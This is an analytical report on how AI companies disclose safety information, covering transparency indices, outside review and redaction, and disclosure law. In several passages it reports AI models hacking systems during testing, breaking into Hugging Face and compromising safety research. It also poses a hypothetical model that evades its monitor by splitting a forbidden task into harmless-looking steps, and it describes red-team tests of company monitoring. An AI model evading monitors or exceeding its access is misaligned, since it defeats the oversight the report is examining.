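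### Writing to the list

A high score on any disclosure index means a company has published the listed items, whether or not they are true or reassuring. A company could report that its safeguards fail half the time and earn the same point as one whose safeguards work. IBM's 95 is therefore not evidence that its models are safer than Anthropic's. In the Future of Life Institute's grades, eight of the nine companies did better on information sharing than they did overall, and Meta got the same grade for both, which suggests that openness and good practice don't always go together.

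Companies that know which items an index scores can tailor their disclosures to those items. In 2024 the Foundation Model Transparency Index began asking companies to submit their own reports, and the companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 items each. Wan and colleagues attribute much of that year's rise in the average score, from 37 to 58, to this change. Readers gained facts that had been secret, though the companies didn't become more open in general.

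The same effect makes it harder to compare companies. In 2025, six of the 13 didn't submit a report, so the researchers collected the information themselves. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. The score of Mistral, one of the six, fell by 37 points. Part of that fall may be due only to the missing report, although a company that won't spend a few days explaining its practices is also not being very open.

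Writing to the list does more damage when a weak answer earns full credit. Suppose an index gives a point to any company that tests its model for dangerous abilities. Aldra's maker could run one easy test, publish the result and collect the point. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own work, since they score whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. Researchers can raise the standard each year, as the transparency index did, but then they can't easily tell whether companies have improved. Keeping a few items secret until grading ends would also make it harder to write to the list, but it would give companies less guidance on what to publish.

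### Why page counts say little

The length of a system card is the easiest thing to measure. According to Workroom Productions (2026), a site for software testers, the June 2024 card for Claude 3.5 had six pages of assessment. The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview had more than 200 pages, including sections on honesty and evasion and a psychologist's analysis. Some of the extra length clearly reflects extra testing.

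But length is a poor measure of openness, and the result depends on the unit. Charts and wide margins inflate page counts, while word counts miss results that appear only in charts. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a project that turns system cards into trading cards so that people can compare them, puts the GPT-6 Astra system card at 28,000 words. Yet OpenAI's account of the research-bug test omits the threshold, which would have helped readers more than another ten pages.

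A longer card also takes more time to read, about two hours for 28,000 words at an ordinary speed, and a bad result is easier to miss on page 180 than on page 3. Simula complained that Anthropic had included the bad news in the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but given it little prominence. A page count or a list of items would reward Anthropic for that card, since neither accounts for where the information appears.

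### Where the counts agree and conflict

Eight companies appear in both the transparency index, which covers 2025, and the Future of Life Institute's index, which covers the first half of 2026.

| Company | Group in Wan and colleagues | Overall grade, Future of Life Institute | Information sharing grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Middle | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | Middle | C | B− |
| Google | Middle | C | B− |
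| Meta | Middle | D+ | D+ |
| Alibaba | Middle | D− | D |
| DeepSeek | Middle | F | D− |
| xAI | Bottom | F | D |
| Mistral | Bottom | F | D− |

Both indices place xAI and Mistral near the bottom. They differ most on DeepSeek, which is in the same group as OpenAI in the transparency index but fails in the other. DeepSeek releases its models for anyone to download, and a transparency index can credit technical details that matter less to an expert on catastrophic risk.

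Anthropic does well in most of the comparisons. Its Claude Code was also the only agent for which Staufer and colleagues found information on all eight safety fields. But these results aren't fully independent. The researchers often read the same system cards and policies, so publishing a lot can raise a company's score in every comparison.

The studies also seem to disagree about which subjects companies avoid. Wan and colleagues found that companies said especially little about how people use their models, while Partnership on AI saw significant progress in that area. Partnership on AI was writing more recently and praised the leading organisations, whereas Wan and colleagues' index averaged all 13 companies. Both could be right if a few large companies have begun to publish detailed usage data and most others haven't.

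Wan and colleagues also found that companies usually publish some tests of their models' risks. This seems to conflict with the nearly empty record for Chinese releases and the missing safety results for agents, but much of the difference comes from what each study counted. The transparency index covered only each company's flagship model, which gets the most attention at launch. Staufer's team studied products built on such models, and SemiAnalysis included every minor release. A company may therefore publish a careful safety report for its best-known model and almost nothing about the agent or smaller version that a customer uses.

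## Outside review and who controls its publication

Outsiders can count only the omissions they know to look for in a company's documents. A reviewer with access to internal records can find others. But the company usually decides who gets access, what they see and how much of their report the public may read. It can therefore keep a fact out of the published review as well as the system card.

### Five decisions behind a review

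| Decision | Usual arrangement for AI companies | How it can mislead readers |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the reviewer | The company | It picks a lenient or inexpert one |
| Who pays | The company, donors or a government | A reviewer who hopes for more work softens the findings |
| What the reviewer sees | Whatever the contract allows | The worst evidence stays in a file that nobody mentions |
| Who may redact | The company, for non-public information | The conclusion appears without the facts that qualify it |
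| Who decides on publication | Sometimes the company, through a veto | Favourable reviews appear and unfavourable ones don't |

According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, developers who give outside reviewers access to non-public information usually do so under one-off contracts that the public rarely sees, and they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the review.

Even honest reviewers can't make up for a company's control over publication. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that Aldra is dangerous, and that a typical reviewer clears 90 percent of safe models and 20 percent of dangerous ones. If Aldra's maker commissions one review and has to publish it, a favourable review lowers the chance that Aldra is dangerous to 9 percent.

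Suppose the company can commission three reviews in private and publish a favourable one if it gets any. It will get at least one for 49 percent of dangerous models and for nearly all safe ones. A published favourable review then cuts the chance that the model is dangerous only to 17 percent. This assumes that the reviewers make mistakes independently. Reviewers who see the same evidence tend to make the same mistakes, so the real effect would be smaller. As with private variants on Chatbot Arena, readers could correct for the effect if they knew how many reviews the company had commissioned.

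### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on how incentives affect reviewers comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Certain plants there had to hire an outside auditor to measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in which the researchers worked with the state regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random.

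Plants in the new system got an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, large enough to cover the cost of a proper audit. Engineers then repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot). Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59 percent. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. The plants they audited then reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters.

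Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the old results can't be blamed on a few dishonest firms. But the researchers introduced the changes together, so nobody can tell how much each one contributed. A government that assigned AI reviewers at random, but let companies pay the reviewers and never repeated their tests, might get little benefit.

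The findings apply only partly to AI. An engineer can put a second probe in the same chimney, and a second reviewer could rerun a sample of cyber tests, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a model would undermine human control. Random assignment also needs a pool of interchangeable auditors, and few organisations can assess the most advanced models. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reports doubts about the state of the science and the independence of the field.

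In Gujarat, the auditors' reports went to a regulator that could punish a plant, so the experiment can't show what happens when the company under review is allowed to redact the report before anyone else reads it.

Money may also matter less in AI than access. METR runs on donations, and its *Updates* page records about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months in 2026. It can survive without a fee from Anthropic, but it needs the company to grant it access again. An evaluator that fears losing access has the same reason to be gentle as a Gujarat auditor who feared losing a client. AI companies do pay some reviewers. Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's AI arm, as its first embedded evaluator, meaning that Faculty's staff work inside the company. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) links to an earlier article on that deal.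 According to that article's web address, Anthropic pays the firm and has admitted this isn't how it should work.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. For the first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions, so the reviewers could see what would be withheld from the public. METR said at the time that its practices would not withstand a developer who tried to game the review.

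Some published reviews are unfavourable. Anthropic concluded in its February report that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR was criticising the argument for this conclusion, which could still be true. It also published an updated review that anticipated changes to Anthropic's public report. A company that wanted to publish only praise would have tried to stop METR from publishing this criticism.

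METR has also published weaknesses it found by attacking the companies' defences. One of its employees spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026. In October, METR published a similar three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring, done by one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety group. Both tests found new vulnerabilities. But readers can't tell from a list of published reviews whether a company ever blocked one. METR could settle that by also listing every review it starts.

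In the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, a reason that gets weaker as models improve. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

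The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers learned of this only because METR had seen both versions, and because Anthropic allowed the criticism to be published when it could have vetoed the review. The reviewers made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but kept their conclusions. They described the review as "relatively lightweight", and because they relied on the internal report alone, they would have missed anything that Anthropic had left out of it.

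Preparing for a review can also turn up things the company had missed. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three hacks its models had carried out during testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found more transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, and that these contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. By Anthropic's account the July count was an honest mistake, but it might have gone uncorrected if nobody outside had asked for the records.

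### An assessment with most of the key evidence redacted

In August 2026, METR went from reading Anthropic's reports to working inside the company. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that by mid-October six METR staff had company hardware, workspace and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic gave up any veto over publication of METR's risk analysis.

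METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research appeared on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

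METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measurement was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, on which scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from every developer, the figure was 1.4 times. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than others. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

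The public can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The evaluators could still publish their main conclusions about risk, and they included a table showing which important evidence they could and couldn't discuss. Like a sentence saying whether a company ran a test, that table is useful because readers at least know that the evidence exists and that someone independent has seen it.

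Readers still have to trust METR's interpretation, which is difficult here because the evidence was ambiguous. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. Another expert might have read the same evidence differently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took the assessment to mean that METR had seen no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. That conclusion is alarming enough to warrant a second opinion, but nobody outside METR and Anthropic has seen enough of the evidence to give one.

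Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says more generally that, because some safety information is dangerous or commercially sensitive, the company gives evaluators deep access and asks them to publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

Anthropic's explanation for the redactions is plausible. A detailed account of how AI speeds up research would show others how to do the same, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been calling on the industry to slow down. Anthropic also showed the evidence to a reviewer bound to secrecy, which a company hiding an embarrassing result would be less likely to do. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over competitors, and it made them while preparing to sell shares. Readers can't separate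 the two motives because they can't see how much a rival could have done with each redacted item.

Trade secrets are a weaker explanation for the wording of the August risk report, which put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

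METR judged that the August report had understated the acceleration. An editor shortening the text might have kept the central estimate and cut the doubt without meaning to mislead. But the missing sentence contains no technical detail a competitor could copy, and it concerns whether the company had crossed its own threshold.

Anthropic redacted nothing in October, when it could veto the whole review. In November it redacted most of the key evidence, although it had given up its veto. The obvious reason is that METR had seen far more confidential material by then. To judge how much control a company used, readers should therefore check the redactions as well as the contract.

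### The Hugging Face investigation

METR also investigated the July incident in which OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. METR calls its work a "brief independent investigation" of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. The incident also raised questions about OpenAI's security and management, which fall outside that scope.

On 28 July, METR published an outline of how outsiders could investigate such incidents. It set out the questions a thorough investigation should answer, the access investigators might need and how they should share their findings. Readers can use this list to spot any questions the investigation leaves unanswered, but they can't check the analysis itself because, as Cotra pointed out, METR withheld its code and prompts.

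*Контроль публикаций отчетов о рисках ИИ OpenAI и Anthropic*, a Ukrainian news site's summary of a Reuters story, says that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report on the incident and removed non-public information. Protecting secrets requires deleting certain facts, but it doesn't require changing the tone. The researchers said that the main findings had not changed. That may well be true, but order and tone still affect what readers take away. The MBA students who read a president's letter relied most on whatever came first.

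### Bargaining over the right to publish

In September 2026, Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) then reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its sources were two unnamed people familiar with the talks.

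According to Stan's account of the Reuters story, both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, though Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that the account didn't fit all its work. It said evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but it kept a right to review and approve reports from new firms while those firms learned how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports, but that it usually removed confidential details and evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

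The unnamed sources may have had their own interest in the negotiations. But Anthropic's reply confirms part of their account, because a right to approve a new firm's report is a form of editorial control. That control is strongest over the reviewers with the least experience and reputation, who are least able to resist it.

The companies mainly feared that evaluators working inside one company would take its secrets to another. That fear has some basis, since METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers probed METR's public systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

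Some of the proposed protections would make reviews worse. Employees with complaints would speak less freely to evaluators if company staff watched the evaluators at work. Banning evaluators who work inside one company from working at a second at the same time would shrink an already small pool and leave each evaluator more dependent on one company.

Such a general ban would also rule out comparisons that readers need. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* explains that METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company could then approve the release of non-public evidence. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. When four competitors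 take part in one exercise, a company that refuses or redacts heavily stands out.

Another person told Reuters that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge risk. Careful redaction can often separate the two. Suppose a reviewer writes that Aldra evaded its monitor in 12 of 40 trials by splitting a forbidden task into harmless-looking steps. Deleting the method would make it harder for others to evade the monitor the same way, but an attacker can't do much with a failure rate, so deleting "12 of 40" would protect only the company's reputation.

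### Models the UK institute didn't get

A company can also avoid an unwelcome review by declining to take part. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the UK AI Security Institute. This raised fears in Britain that only the US government could review the most advanced models. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the institute would not get new models from either company. This was Anthropic's second refusal in a month.

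The institute had found that Claude Mythos 5 was more likely than older models to compromise safety research, and had reported an incident of unsanctioned behaviour by the same model during its cyber tests. Anthropic might have wanted to avoid a strict examiner, but an incident during testing is also a fair reason for a company to be careful about where it sends its next model. Pressure from the US government or a tight release schedule could have had the same result.

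METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release and published a summary on 22 September, so Anthropic did allow some outside review. That weakens the case that Anthropic was trying to hide a bad result, though a company that accepts one reviewer and refuses another is still choosing its reviewer. If OpenAI refused the institute at all, the refusal was brief or partial, since the institute later tested both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

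A refusal is weaker evidence than a withheld result, because the company can't be sure what the institute would have found. The evidence is stronger if the company had submitted similar models before, or if its own tests gave it a good idea of what the institute would find. Both were true of Anthropic, so readers should ask for a specific reason each time it declines.

### Whether companies act on the findings

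An independent, thorough and public review can still change nothing. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public evidence that companies had acted on outsiders' findings. They collected 449 reports on advanced models, published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, and identified 1,120 separate findings.

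Of these, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under the developers' own published frameworks. The researchers classed 179 as significant risks, using criteria set beforehand. For 154 of those 179, or 86 percent, they found no specific and proportionate response from the company. To count, a response had to be a concrete step, such as a new safeguard or an access restriction, that the company had publicly linked to the finding.

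That standard counts only the responses that companies disclose, so it probably understates how much they do. A company that quietly fixed a flaw would count as not having responded, yet it may have a good reason for saying nothing, since announcing a fix can point attackers to customers who still run the old version. If companies had secretly dealt with half of the 154 findings, the true response rate would be 57 percent instead of 14. Outsiders can't tell which figure is closer, and this silence removes much of the pressure that a public review is supposed to create.

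Governments added little pressure. The researchers found signs that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case led to binding action. In Gujarat, by contrast, plants cut their pollution after the auditors became more honest, presumably because the regulator now had accurate readings and could act on them. The Belfer Center researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in fields such as food, drugs, transport and finance. They recommend a formal process in which companies respond to findings and someone verifies the repairs.

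### Four levels of assurance

Readers also need to know how much a reviewer could find out. A reviewer who did a light review of one document and one who spent eleven weeks inside a company can both conclude, "we agree that the risk is low". *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish between such reviews. Assurance means an independent party's stated opinion on whether a claim is supported, given at a stated level of confidence.

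| Level | What it involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system | The best of current practice, proposed as a baseline for all advanced AI |
| AAL-2 | The auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
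| AAL-3 | The auditor takes still fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The auditor can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's October review fits the first level because the reviewers relied on Anthropic's own report. The November assessment has some features of the second, because METR examined data and interviewed staff, but it covered only one question rather than the whole company. No current review offers the highest level of confidence. When METR agrees that a risk is low, its conclusion depends on the company not having deceived it in a way it couldn't detect.

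*Frontier AI Auditing* also makes recommendations on most of the five decisions. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, and standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. People would have to wait before moving between a company and an audit firm. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of confirming the ones a company prefers, and the company could correct factual errors but not shape the conclusions. A few members of the audit team could read especially sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. Findings would expire when the facts behind them changed, since a new model can make a review out of date within weeks.

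The proposal has looser requirements for publication. Outsiders could receive a summary or a redacted version, while the full report went to the company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators. An auditor at a high assurance level could therefore learn a great deal while the public learned very little. This suits a bank deciding whether it can safely buy a product, but not a scientist who wants to dispute the auditor's reasoning. For that reason, Cotra puts published evidence ahead of verdicts.

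The Gujarat results suggest that auditors need supervision too. The proposal recommends a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that oversees the accountants of listed companies, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It also asks AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for independent studies of audit quality. Its contributors include people at METR and other organisations that might carry out the audits, so they would gain from greater demand for audits, but they are also asking for stricter supervision of their own work.

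## What the law requires companies to say

An AI company can negotiate with a reviewer over what the public sees, but the law determines some of it. In the United States, much depends on whether the company lied, told a misleading half-truth or said nothing. Most selective disclosure consists of half-truths, which are harder to punish than lies, and silence, which is the hardest to punish.

### Lies, half-truths and silence

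False claims about AI have already cost companies money. Delphia, a small investment adviser, told clients between 2019 and 2023 that it used AI and their personal data to choose investments, but it had never built the technology. In March 2024 it paid $225,000 to settle SEC charges, without admitting or denying them.

Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against securities fraud, covers some true statements as well as false ones. Manatt's *The Bounds of Silence* quotes the relevant part, which bans making untrue statements of material fact or leaving out a material fact "necessary in order to make the statements made" not misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. An investor who sues must also show that the company knew it was misleading people or was reckless about it.

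The leading case on omissions is *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024). Macquarie owned a business that stored, among other things, a high-sulphur fuel for ships. A new international limit on sulphur threatened demand for that fuel, and Macquarie didn't discuss the limit in its reports. Moab, an investor, sued, arguing that an SEC regulation called Item 303 had required the company to disclose the threat. The Supreme Court unanimously held that breaking a duty to disclose is not enough for a private suit under Rule 10b-5(b). The omission must make something the company did say misleading. The Court sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether Macquarie had misled anyone.

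The Court described half-truths as statements that "state the truth only so far as it goes" and omit critical qualifying information (quoted in Baker and Dikkers, 2024, *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab*). A pure omission is a failure to speak when nothing about the situation gives the silence a special meaning (Cleary Gottlieb, *Supreme Court Rejects Private Cause of Action for "Pure Omissions"*). Justice Sotomayor's example was a child who has eaten a whole cake. Telling his parents that he had dessert is a half-truth, while saying nothing about the cake is a pure omission.

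Suppose the maker of Aldra sells shares. If it tells investors that Aldra resisted every attack in March but omits that attackers got through in April, it has probably told a half-truth. If it never mentions attacks, investors will struggle to sue under this part of the rule. According to the Supreme Court's official summary, the SEC can still enforce its own disclosure requirements. But the SEC would need a requirement that covers the missing fact, and Item 303 concerns the company's finances and operations, not its safety tests as such.

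If Aldra's maker had published results from the same test with every model for three years and then stopped, an investor could argue that the circumstances gave its silence a meaning under the Court's definition. Economists would recognise the reasoning from the theory of unraveling, in which silence has a meaning when readers know that a company has a result. The argument would be a new use of the ruling, and a court might well reject it.

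Many safety conclusions are opinions. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement, which a company files before selling shares, can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about how it reached that opinion. For example, a company might say it believes its conduct is lawful when it has never asked a lawyer. By the same reasoning, "we believe Aldra is safe" could mislead investors if the company had hardly tested it.

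Anthropic's August statement that AI progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2" shows that the line can be hard to draw. The private version of the report added that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. A critic could call that doubt critical qualifying information. Anthropic could reply that the public sentence accurately reported its central estimate, which was below 2. A court would also have to decide whether the difference mattered to investors.

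### Stricter rules for a share sale

The law on silence is stricter for a registration statement. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* notes that the Court contrasted Rule 10b-5 with Section 11(a) of the Securities Act of 1933. That section lets people who bought the shares sue if the statement left out a material fact that the rules required, even if nothing it did say was misleading. They don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive.

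Buyers' claims can be very large. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, offers 825 million shares from the company and some existing shareholders. Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*, relaying a CNBC report, puts the offering at about $68.5 billion. If Anthropic had left out a fact it should have included and the shares then fell by 10 percent, buyers could claim nearly $7 billion, though the company could reduce that by showing that the fall had other causes.

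Anthropic revised one warning in its filing twice in about two weeks. Zinner compares the versions. On 26 October, the company warned that it "may not identify" a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its safety policy for AI doubling the pace of progress. On 10 November, it said it had met that threshold, and deleted a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

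A lawsuit against Alphabet, Google's parent company, suggests one reason for such changes. In 2018 Google found that a software bug had exposed private data from its social network, Google+. In its next quarterly reports, Alphabet told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that describing a risk as hypothetical can mislead investors if it has already happened, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million to settle the case. Anthropic's lawyers would have had a similar reason to replace "may" with "have". But Anthropic might also have learned more between October and November.

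Anthropic based this decision on expected rather than observed progress. Its policy allows this because the policy applies if the company either observes or expects two years' worth of progress in one year. Waiting for proof could mean acting too late, because a model's benchmark scores appear only after the research that produced it. But outsiders can't check a private forecast. Zinner points out that Anthropic didn't specify in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

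Writing on 12 November, two days after the filing, Zinner also found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic had, however, promised to publish more about acceleration soon.

### Deceiving customers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, can act against deceptive practices whether or not anyone bought shares. Under its policy, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. The FTC considers the overall impression a claim gives and doesn't have to prove intent. It also expects a company to have evidence for a factual claim before making it, so a company can break the law by advertising an accuracy rate it never properly tested.

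The case of Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, shows how this applies to a test score. It advertised the tool as 98 percent accurate. According to the FTC, independent tests on general-purpose text found it 53 percent accurate, about the same as chance, because the underlying model had been built to judge academic writing. In August 2025 the FTC finalized an order that forbids Workado to make such claims without reliable evidence and requires it to keep that evidence. Workado paid no fine because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim.

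An AI company runs a similar risk if it publishes its best score on a narrow test and customers will take the score as a measure of everyday accuracy. It can reduce the risk by describing the test accurately. A bare user count is safer. "Thirty million people use Aldra every week" makes no explicit claim about quality, so the company can probably leave out the error rate lawfully. "Thirty million people trust Aldra to get their taxes right" is much closer to a claim that needs evidence.

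Consumer law also treats pure silence differently from half-truths, but it can still punish silence as unfair. In 1984 the FTC considered the case of International Harvester, a tractor maker that had failed to warn farmers properly that hot fuel could spurt from the tank when they opened the cap. The agency decided that the silence wasn't deceptive but was unfair, because it caused serious injuries that farmers couldn't reasonably have avoided. Silence about a dangerous fault in an AI model could be unfair for the same reason, though silence about a mediocre benchmark score almost certainly wouldn't be.

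The FTC is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported in September that the inquiry came amid scrutiny of security incidents the companies had not disclosed before. In October, a spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that the agency had subpoenaed both companies over potential consumer protection violations (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that each set of demands runs to 50 pages and covers marketing materials as well as incidents and safeguards. Investigators could use this material to compare what the companies told customers with what the companies knew.

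On 26 October, the day Anthropic's filing became public, the FTC demanded testimony from its executives. It said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. A subpoena is a request for evidence, and the agency has not announced any finding against the companies.

### Duties written for AI companies

General laws on fraud and deception mostly punish false or misleading statements, but newer laws in California, New York and the European Union require AI companies to disclose certain information.

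| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | European Union: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of the most advanced models, with the fullest duties for those with yearly revenue above $500 million | Much the same group, with the same revenue line | Companies offering general-purpose models in the EU, with the fullest duties for the most powerful models |
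| What the public sees | A safety framework, and a transparency report with each new model | A safety framework and other risk documents | A summary of training data, and summaries of safety documents where the code considers them necessary |
| What goes to officials | Summaries of risks from internal use, usually every three months, and serious incidents | Company disclosures, and safety incidents within 72 hours | Technical documents, safety reports on powerful models and serious incidents |
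| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3 percent of yearly worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, usually called SB 53, requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risks. The state can penalise a developer that breaks its own framework, so the commitments in it are legally binding. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the report on each new model must include the results of risk assessments made under the framework and describe any involvement of outside evaluators. A system card that contains this information meets the reporting requirement.

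The company writes the framework, so it largely decides which assessments it will have to report. A company that promises more tests, or harder ones, has more ways to break its promise. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. This is sensible legal caution, but it means California may not be able to enforce every promise in the better-known Responsible Scaling Policy.

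SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) limits the term to risks of a single incident that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a particular kind of behaviour, such as expert help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. The ban therefore does not cover an inflated coding score or a misleading account of a chatbot that harms thousands of people one at a time. The law also exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

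It may be hard to find out whether a company has broken the law. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group campaigns for stronger rules, but SB 53 does lack a requirement for outside audits.

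New York lawmakers first wrote a tougher version of the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and she and the legislature agreed on changes that brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the changes cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* adds that the attorney general can sue over false statements, but private citizens can't sue under the Act.

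New York's law may become stricter without another vote in the legislature. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write rules, which could specify what companies must report.

Neither state's penalties are large for the leading companies. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion, so a $1 million penalty would equal about 12 minutes of sales. At the same rate, 3 percent of a year's sales would be about $1.3 billion. The risk of bad publicity may still deter companies from breaking the state laws, and a company that misled California about a risk could also face shareholder lawsuits.

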